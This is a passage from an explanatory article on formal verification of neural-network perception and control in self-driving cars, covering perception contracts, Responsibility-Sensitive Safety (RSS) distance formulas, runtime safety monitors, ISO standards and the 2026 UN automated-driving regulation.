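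Even then, the problem had to be small. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the study reduced the images from 200 by 360 pixels in color to 8 by 16 in gray, or from 216,000 values to 128. It also replaced the GAN with a smaller network trained to imitate it. A controller can follow a painted line at that resolution but could hardly detect a pedestrian.

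The approach assumes that the generator can produce every picture the camera might record. The taxiing study's recall metric can check this only on a sample. Estornell and colleagues object more generally that learned image models may omit real pictures, so the computed set may leave out states the vehicle can reach.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) points out that a GAN's extra inputs have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell from a proof over all their values between −1 and 1 which light or weather it covers. Some later image models omit these inputs and generate only one image for each position, so a proof can't cover any variation in the light.

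Akinwande's team built an image generator that takes physical quantities, such as lighting, as inputs alongside the vehicle's state. The state determines the shapes in the picture, and the physical quantities then rescale and shift the picture's channels, much like the contrast and brightness formula that Mohapatra and colleagues used for traffic signs. The generator reproduced unseen frames more accurately than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. It trained in less than a minute on a data-center graphics processor.

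Researchers combined most of the techniques described above to verify an emergency-braking system. They divided the starting states into cells and ran simulations to search each cell for a crash. If they found none, they used reachability analysis to try to prove the cell safe. When needed, they also split the cell, unrolled several steps and worked backward from the unsafe states. With an existing GAN that generates grayscale images, this method showed every cell to be either safe or unsafe, whereas the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the state space undecided. With the researchers' own generator and color images, for which no one had previously reported results, it decided over 80%.

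The percentages measure how often the verifier reaches an answer, not how often the car stops in time. Settled cells include both those the team proved safe and those in which it found an unsafe run. The team marks a whole cell as unsafe even if only one corner of it is.

The team's verification also allows the lighting to change freely from one frame to the next, although the lighting stayed constant during each training drive. A proof under this assumption covers steady light too. But a system might fail only when the light flickers in the worst possible way, much as Ghalan and colleagues' steering network failed only in patchy fog.

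### Calculating the picture from geometry

Estornell's team avoids learned pictures by calculating how each object in the scene moves. They cut a picture into its parts and give each part a mask α, which is 1 where the part covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. When the state changes, each part turns or shifts by an amount that follows from the state. With a single part in front of a background, a pixel of the new picture is

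α × (part) + (1 − α) ×

For several parts, the program applies this formula repeatedly, starting from the back, so that near objects cover distant ones.

One example is a machine with two linked arms. Turning the first arm rotates its part of the picture and carries the second arm along, so the second arm's part rotates and shifts. If the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, the program computes a lower and an upper linear bound for every pixel over that range. A pixel near the arm's edge may show the arm at some angles and the background at others, so its bounds have to include both. CROWN then propagates the bounds through the controller, and the arm's equations of motion give the range of angles at the next step.

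The team proves that the resulting set contains every state the system can reach, provided that the formula produces exactly the pictures the controller receives. It does in their tests, because a computer program draws the pictures. The tests cover a pole on a cart, a pendulum and the two linked arms, but no vehicles.

The examples closest to driving in Mitra and colleagues' survey are again aircraft, including vision-based landing. A runway is flat, has a known shape and carries standard markings, so a geometric model can capture much of its appearance. But Estornell and colleagues note that NNLander-VeriF, one of these landing methods, can handle only rotation combined with a shift.

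To model a street, an engineer would need a mask and a position for every parked car, tree and pedestrian, and a picture of whatever each one hides. The model would also need shadows and reflections, which move differently from the objects that cause them. If the pictures of the parts are wrong, the proof covers the wrong scene, just as it would with a learned generator. But an engineer can read this model's assumptions directly instead of having to discover them by sampling.

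### Limiting the perception error

A perception contract sets a limit on perception error. Showing that the whole vehicle is safe then requires a proof that the rest of the vehicle stays safe when errors are within that limit, and evidence that perception stays within it.

The proof can be very simple. In the lane example, suppose the network estimates the car's offset instead of steering, and a conventional controller corrects half of the estimated offset. If the true offset is x and the estimate is x + n, the next offset is

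x′ = x − 0.5(x + n) = 0.5x − 0.5n

If the error n never exceeds r meters in either direction, a car that starts within r meters of the center stays within that distance, because half of r plus half of r is r. The car has 0.67 meters to spare, so it can tolerate any error up to that size. The argument doesn't involve images or ReLUs, so it holds for a perception network of any size.

A more detailed contract can allow larger errors in some positions. When the car is exactly in the center, even an error of 1.34 meters only moves it to the edge of its margin. When it is already at the left edge, an error of 0.67 meters that makes it seem centered is the most it can tolerate, because any larger error would steer it further left. But an error of 2 meters the other way is harmless, since it only makes the car steer too far back toward the right. The contract that captures all of this is

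|x − n| ≤ 1.34 m

This condition allows every error within the simple limit of 0.67 meters, and many larger ones. Mitra and colleagues report that a single limit works when surroundings hardly change but becomes too restrictive as they vary more. Researchers therefore also write contracts as logical formulas, decision trees or small neural networks.

To test whether perception meets the contract, researchers compare the network's estimates with measured offsets. For lane keeping, they have used optimization to find the contract that fits as much of the collected data as possible while still guaranteeing the vehicle's safety. The safety proof therefore holds by construction if the network meets the contract, and any weakness shows up as estimates that break it.

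If the estimate from one frame in 10,000 breaks the contract, a camera recording 30 frames per second will produce a violation about every five and a half minutes. The car won't necessarily crash, since the next frames may correct the error, but the proof no longer applies from that moment.

Mitra and colleagues list lane keeping for simulated vehicles and agricultural robots among the uses of perception contracts, alongside automated aircraft landing and formation flight. In the landing study, researchers also used contracts to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. They began with a wide range of lighting and sun angles and narrowed it until both the proof and the data supported a contract. A carmaker could use a similar procedure to find the sun angles at which to switch its system off, but the answer would be only as good as the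 pictures collected at those angles.

### Patterns of errors

A contract of this kind applies to each estimate separately, so it can't allow one bad frame but rule out five in a row. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that sets a requirement on sequences of estimates instead. It analyzes the vehicle without its camera and network, assumes that perception could report anything, and derives which sequences would keep the vehicle safe. This is the weakest possible requirement, because every network whose estimates keep the vehicle safe satisfies it. Their example is an airplane following a center line.

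Another approach replaces the hard limit with probabilities. Engineers test the network on labeled pictures and count how often it gives each answer for each true state, such as how often it reports no pedestrian when there is one. These frequencies become the probabilities in a model of the vehicle's motion, and a probabilistic model checker computes the chance that the vehicle ever reaches an unsafe state. One study in the survey applies this to an airplane, and another to a car approaching a pedestrian in a city.

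The usual model assumes that the network's errors in different frames are independent given the true state, which can make the risk look far too small. If a network misses pedestrians in 10% of frames, the model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing the same pedestrian five times in a row. But if the network always misses people in dark coats and no one else, and one pedestrian in ten wears a dark coat, the real chance is 1 in 10. Engineers would put the same error counts into the model whether the misses were independent or all due to dark coats.

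One remedy is to use separate probabilities for different conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends abstractions of perception that depend on the scenario, because they show how a network's behavior varies with its surroundings. A proof could then treat a drive as a chain of scenarios, such as a sunny stretch followed by a tunnel. Every state in which the car can leave one scenario must be among the starting states covered by the next proof. Splitting the drive this way keeps each reachability problem short, but someone has to list the scenarios and test perception in each.

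### Error bounds that depend on the state

Geng and colleagues also let the error bound vary, but with the vehicle's state. A camera's pictures may blur at high speed, and lidar rays may reflect off a wall only when the car faces it at a certain angle. A single bound has to be large enough for the worst of these states. In the lane example, suppose estimates are off by up to 0.6 meters in bends and 0.1 meters on straight roads. With a single bound, one can prove only that the car stays within about 0.6 meters of center, even on straight roads, while separate bounds make it possible to prove that it settles to within about 0.1 meters on a long straight road.

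Their method has four steps:

1. Record many drives, with both the true states and the network's estimates.
2. Divide the possible states into regions. A search program tries different divisions and looks for one in which perception errors add as little as possible to the reachable sets.
3. Use conformal prediction to compute an error bound for each region from the recorded drives.
4. Run a reachability analysis, widening the set at each step by the bound for the region it is in.

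If the computed set crosses a border between regions, the analysis splits into branches and follows each part with its own bound. The branches can multiply until the calculation becomes too slow, so the program merges those whose sets overlap. Merging makes the sets larger but keeps their number manageable.

Dividing the permitted failure rate among regions of the state space can also require less data than dividing it among time steps. If a 1% rate is split equally among four regions, each region gets 0.25% and needs at least 399 recorded drives. Splitting it equally among the 300 frames of a ten-second drive would require at least 29,999 recorded drives.

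The team tested the method on two systems. The first was the mountain car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A network estimated the car's state from pictures. The second was an F1/10-scale racing car, where a network estimated the state from lidar and a conventional controller steered. In both systems, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with an earlier method whose bounds vary over time.

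The guarantee covers the whole of a new drive, provided the drive is of limited length and begins and unfolds under the same conditions as the recorded ones. If each drive lasts ten seconds and 1% of drives are allowed to fail, the car could leave its computed sets once every 17 minutes on average. Leaving them doesn't necessarily mean a crash, but a carmaker would need a far lower failure rate, and halving the permitted rate doubles the number of recorded drives needed.

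For the remaining failures, Zheng and colleagues propose a monitor that watches the learned controller while the car drives and hands control to a simpler, verified controller if something goes wrong. Mitra and colleagues point out that a monitor can't check a perception contract directly, because that requires the true state, which the car doesn't know. For the taxiing airplane, researchers got around this by writing the requirement only in terms of the network's estimates, so that a monitor can check the sequence of estimates as it arrives. But if the camera misses a pedestrian in every frame, the estimates are consistent with an empty road, so the monitor would not detect the failure. A verified backup controller that relies on the same camera would not brake either.

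## What has been certified for vehicles on the road

Companies justify putting automated vehicles on the road mainly with test results. Ghalan and colleagues describe how engineers test a vehicle, fix the failures and test again, and how operators assemble the evidence into a safety case. They write that automotive validation has "barely begun to adopt" formal verification, and that its use on end-to-end driving networks, against the disturbances a vehicle meets on the road, remains largely unexplored. A company could have verified a production network without publishing the proof, but outsiders could not check which property it proved or for which inputs.

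Verification of conventional software is further along. Programmers have used proof assistants, programs that check each step of a mathematical proof, to verify the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system core seL4. Ghalan and colleagues consider such proofs relevant to the parts of a car that run on explicit rules. But a network running on fully verified software can still miss a pedestrian, because the proof establishes only that the computer does the arithmetic as written, not that the network's weights are good.

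Engineers have therefore had more success formalizing what surrounds the networks: driving rules, monitors and backup controllers.

### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published in 2017. The rules include a minimum distance from the car in front. The car's planner can be a neural network or anything else, as long as a separate program rejects commands that break the rules.

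The minimum following distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The formula assumes the worst: the front car brakes at its hardest, B, while the rear car spends its response time ρ still accelerating at a, and then brakes only as hard as it has promised to, b.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 meters before it starts to brake and another 57.8 meters before it stops. The front car stops in 25 meters. The required distance is the difference, about 43 meters.

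The proof is short. In this worst case, the front car slows at least as fast as the rear car until the front car stops, so once the gap starts to shrink, it cannot grow again. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula ensures that the final gap is not negative.

The guarantee depends on the value chosen for B. If the front car hits a stationary truck, it stops almost at once, and the rear car would then need 68 meters. RSS doesn't require drivers to allow for that. It is meant to keep the automated car from causing a crash, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping it out of every crash. For example, a car waiting at a red light can obey every rule and still be hit from behind.

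### Traffic law as formulas

Researchers have also translated parts of the traffic code into temporal logic, the notation in which G means "at all times". Besides the German rules on following distance and overtaking, Manas and colleagues describe formal versions of the rules for right of way and traffic lights at intersections. A simple version of the red-light rule might be

G [light red and car before the line ⇒ car before the line at the next step]

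As written, this rule is sometimes impossible to obey. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 24 meters to stop, so if the light turns red when the car is 10 meters from the line, it cannot avoid breaking the rule. The engineer has to add the yellow phase and decide how hard a driver must brake for it. The engineer also has to decide what terms such as a "sufficient" distance mean. Manas and colleagues mention a project in which legal experts checked whether the formal rules matched the law's intent.

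One variant, signal temporal logic, also measures how well a drive satisfies a rule. For following distance, the score is the smallest margin during the drive. If a car has 6 meters more than it needs, then falls 1 meter short and recovers, the score is −1 meter. Engineers can use the score to compare two planners that both pass, or to search for the drive that comes closest to failing.

According to Manas and colleagues, Rizaldi and colleagues formalized several traffic rules in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and verified some of them, including safe-distance keeping, with machine-checked proofs.

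Rules also conflict. If a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid line, a car that never crosses solid lines will wait until someone tows the van. "Rulebooks" deals with this by ranking the rules, so that the car may break a lower one to satisfy a higher one. This makes driving more sensible but proofs harder, because an engineer can no longer prove that the car never crosses a solid line. The engineer must instead prove that it crosses only when every alternative would break a more important rule, which requires knowing the alternatives.

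Researchers usually start with a subset of the traffic code, such as the rules for highway driving, because encoding all of it takes so much work. Even a complete encoding would do little to show that the network correctly detects whether a light is red.

### Monitors and backup controllers

The runtime monitor and backup controller that Zheng and colleagues propose resemble the "safety cage" architectures that Borg, Englund and colleagues recommended in 2019. Their paper, *Safely Entering the Deep*, combined a review of research with workshops for Swedish automotive experts. In a safety cage, a conventional program keeps the learned component within limits. If RSS sets the limit, the program compares the distance to the car in front with the distance RSS requires, and takes over if the gap gets too small. The backup controller can simply brake in the lane.

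An engineer doesn't have to analyze the planning network to prove that this arrangement is safe. The proof has to show that the monitor detects every violation in time and that the backup controller is safe from every state in which it might take over. If the monitor in the example needed an extra 0.2 seconds to react, ρ would rise to 0.7 seconds and the required distance from 43 to 51 meters.

A cautious monitor brakes when there is no danger, and frequent unnecessary stops are a hazard to the traffic behind. Loosening the monitor's limits reduces these false alarms but may invalidate the proof.

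Verified regions of a network's input space can also be used to monitor the network as it runs. *Verification of the learned model* (Grese and Pasareanu) describes a technique that groups data points with the same label into clusters. A verifier then finds a distance from each cluster's center within which the network's answer is guaranteed to stay the same. The car could store the centers and distances and check whether each new input falls inside a verified region.

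Certifying that a network gives the same answer throughout a region of inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as a classifier that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. A new camera picture would almost never fall inside such a region, because too many pixels change from one picture to the next. As with any certificate of local robustness, the constant answer can be wrong.

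### What happens when perception is wrong

The distance formula, the traffic rules and the monitors all take a description of the surroundings as given. In a car, that description comes largely from the perception networks.

Suppose the true gap in the RSS example is 40 meters but the network reports 45. Because 45 meters is more than the required 43, the monitor does not intervene. If the front car then brakes at its hardest, the rear car can hit it at about 18 km/h. An error in speed has a similar effect. If the front car is traveling at 18 meters per second instead of the reported 20, it will stop sooner, and the required distance is 48 meters.

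The monitor can easily allow for errors of limited size. If the reported distance is at most 2 meters too long and the front car's reported speed is at most 1 meter per second too high, the monitor can assume the worst of both and require 47.6 meters. The proof then holds again, provided that perception errors stay within those limits. This condition is a perception contract.

Such a margin doesn't help if the network misses the front car, because the formula then has no second car to apply to. Similarly, if the network reports a red light as green, the car's own monitor will find no violation of the red-light rule when the car drives through. A second sensor can catch the mistake if it fails at different times from the first, but heavy spray can degrade a camera and a lidar together.

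The rules can still be useful in an investigation. If a car recorded its estimates and the true scene can be reconstructed, an engineer can tell whether the planner broke a rule or perception gave it wrong estimates. But perception is still the hardest part of the safety argument, and the evidence there is mostly statistical.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, covers systems that malfunction. Borg and colleagues explain that engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, and level D requires the strictest development and testing practices. Functions below level A need only ordinary quality management.

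The practices in ISO 26262 depend on code that a person can read. Under the standard, engineers inspect the software and measure how much of its structure their tests have exercised. A simple feed-forward network runs the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single test image can exercise practically every line of code. Coverage would then be close to 100% whether or not the network could recognize pedestrians. The experts in Borg and colleagues' workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep networks.

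*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses an advanced driver-assistance system to show how an AI component rated for ordinary quality management can still create safety risks. A driverless taxi has no driver to control a hazard.

If a network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat while the computer works and the software runs as designed, ISO 26262 does not count the miss as a malfunction. ISO 21448 covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that remain when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI components, and UL 4600 covers the safety argument for an autonomous product as a whole. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also includes ISO/TS 5083, which extends the same principles to vehicles that no longer rely on the driver as the fallback.

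According to Ghalan and colleagues, several of these standards depend on engineers being able to list the ways a component might fail, which is hardest to do for the end-to-end networks that drive best.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard most closely related to neural-network proofs. It sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks in general, not specifically those in cars. An engineer could follow it to certify a network's robustness on all images within a set pixel distance of a stop-sign image. The safety case would still have to address whether those pixel changes are relevant to the hazards on a particular road.

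### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules voted for the first global regulations on fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that agreement and voted under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, each country in the 1998 agreement then has to start its own process to bring the rules into national law.

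Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a news report from the day after the vote, put the wait at about one month, which is inconsistent with the six-month objection period.

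The rules depend mostly on the manufacturer's own argument that its vehicle is safe. A session report reproduced on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describes them as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also stresses that the draft doesn't set a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

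The manufacturer must show that it has tested enough situations. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs that require the manufacturer to explain how it chose its scenarios, how it measured coverage and what target it set. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures, and assessors judge the combined results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, and its claim that miles driven are "not evidence" goes too far, since the paragraphs it quotes include real-world testing as one of the three sources of results. Still, mileage without an account of what happened in those miles would be weak evidence.

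Neither NHTSA's list of provisions nor the paragraphs Foretellix quotes mentions formal proofs about neural networks. A safety case can contain many kinds of evidence, so a manufacturer might try to include a certificate, for example to help meet the requirement for "appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space". An assessor would have to decide how much weight to give it.

That may become clearer as the rules develop. The forum's working group has drafted an interpretation guide, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists simulation credibility and safety cases among its subjects. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group also plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

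WAM reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This requirement would be very hard to turn into a property that a verifier could prove, because the verifier would first need a formula for what that human would do, and nobody has one.

### How a certificate could fit into a safety case

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these roads", into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that collecting the documents each standard requires is no longer enough for automated vehicles, and that someone must also explain why those documents together show that the vehicle is safe.

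Simulation, track tests and road data support different parts of the argument. To support a claim about pedestrians who step into the street, engineers might simulate thousands of combinations of speed, distance and light. Track tests with a dummy could check whether the real car brakes like the simulated one. Road data could show how often people step out and whether the simulated cases match their behavior. Guidance from the University of York requires engineers to validate a simulation's fidelity before using the simulation to justify less real-world testing.

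Suppose a developer wants to claim that fog won't push a car out of its lane. Ghalan's highway network, trained in all four conditions, offers a real example of how a certificate could help. It supports a narrow claim: for every blend of the clear and foggy pictures at the recorded positions, the average change in steering stays below 0.84 degrees. The developer would then need further evidence that

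- the blends resemble fog on a real road;
- the network steers well enough in clear weather;
- a change below 0.84 degrees keeps the car in its lane at the speed it will actually travel;
- nothing important happens between the recorded positions.

The certificate saves the developer from driving at every fog strength, but most of the other claims still need tests.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* uses Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that adds "defeaters" to safety cases. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false. For example, the car left its lane in the low-sun laps on the arterial road even though its average deviation was acceptable, which would be a defeater for the third claim above.

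A certificate has a practical advantage in an audit because an assessor could rerun the proof in minutes instead of relying on the manufacturer's report of a test campaign. Ghalan and colleagues note that any assessor with the network's weights can compute the bounds. But manufacturers may be reluctant to share the weights, and the assessor would also need the images that define the input set.

Retraining a network creates more work for engineers, whatever kind of safety evidence they use. A document summarized by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained network as a new system version, which engineers must validate, verify and assess again before they send it to cars. They can recompute a small network's certificate in minutes, but they must drive the road miles again or argue that the old ones still count.

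### A comparison with aviation

In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a report on using formal methods to check machine learning. Its example was a small network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. This network was a convenient choice because engineers could write down what it should do. Small changes in the sensor readings should change the estimate only slightly, and signs of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life.

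The second requirement follows from how bearings wear out and applies to both healthy and worn bearings, so an engineer can state it without a labeled example. Pedestrian detectors have few requirements of this kind. One might be that the detector should keep detecting a pedestrian who approaches, but stating even that for images requires a model of how a person's appearance changes with distance.

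A maintenance estimate is also much less urgent than a steering command. The report is evidence that regulators and industry can agree on formal requirements for some networks, but it is not a precedent for approving a network that controls an aircraft, let alone one that has to recognize people in a street.

### Proof or statistics

Ghalan and colleagues argue for proof because any test campaign leaves gaps. They cite a 2018 argument by Koopman and Wagner that vehicle-level testing alone can't provide the confidence that deployment requires. Proof is particularly attractive for deliberate attacks, because their frequency in past driving is a poor guide to what an attacker will do next.

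According to the University of York guidance, some vehicle-based tests will always be necessary because simulation and similar methods can show that a system handles known hazards but are less suited to unknown ones. A certificate has the same limitation, since an engineer who has never thought of a mattress on the highway won't include it in an input set. Data from road tests include mattresses about as often as they occur on the road, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

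Statistics also reflect how likely a failure is, whereas a certificate for the full set does not. If the patchy fog that left Ghalan's arterial network without a certificate almost never occurs, a developer might reasonably accept the risk and spend the money on a more common problem.

The UN rules lean toward empirical evidence, emphasizing scenario coverage and monitoring after release. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes the many test methods for automated vehicles as fragmented, with no unified approach to evaluation, and questions what they reveal about the safety of existing systems. More tests don't necessarily make a better safety argument, because a manufacturer could cover 95% of its chosen scenarios and still not know how many crashes to expect.

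Much of the disagreement depends on what causes serious crashes. If most involve conditions engineers can list and describe, such as fog, glare or a car braking hard, then proofs covering those conditions could prevent many crashes, provided the descriptions are accurate and the networks are small enough to verify. If most involve something nobody listed, road data will be more informative. Ghalan and colleagues propose formal verification as a complement to simulation, but even that is still some way off for the networks now in cars, most of which are far too large for current verifiers.
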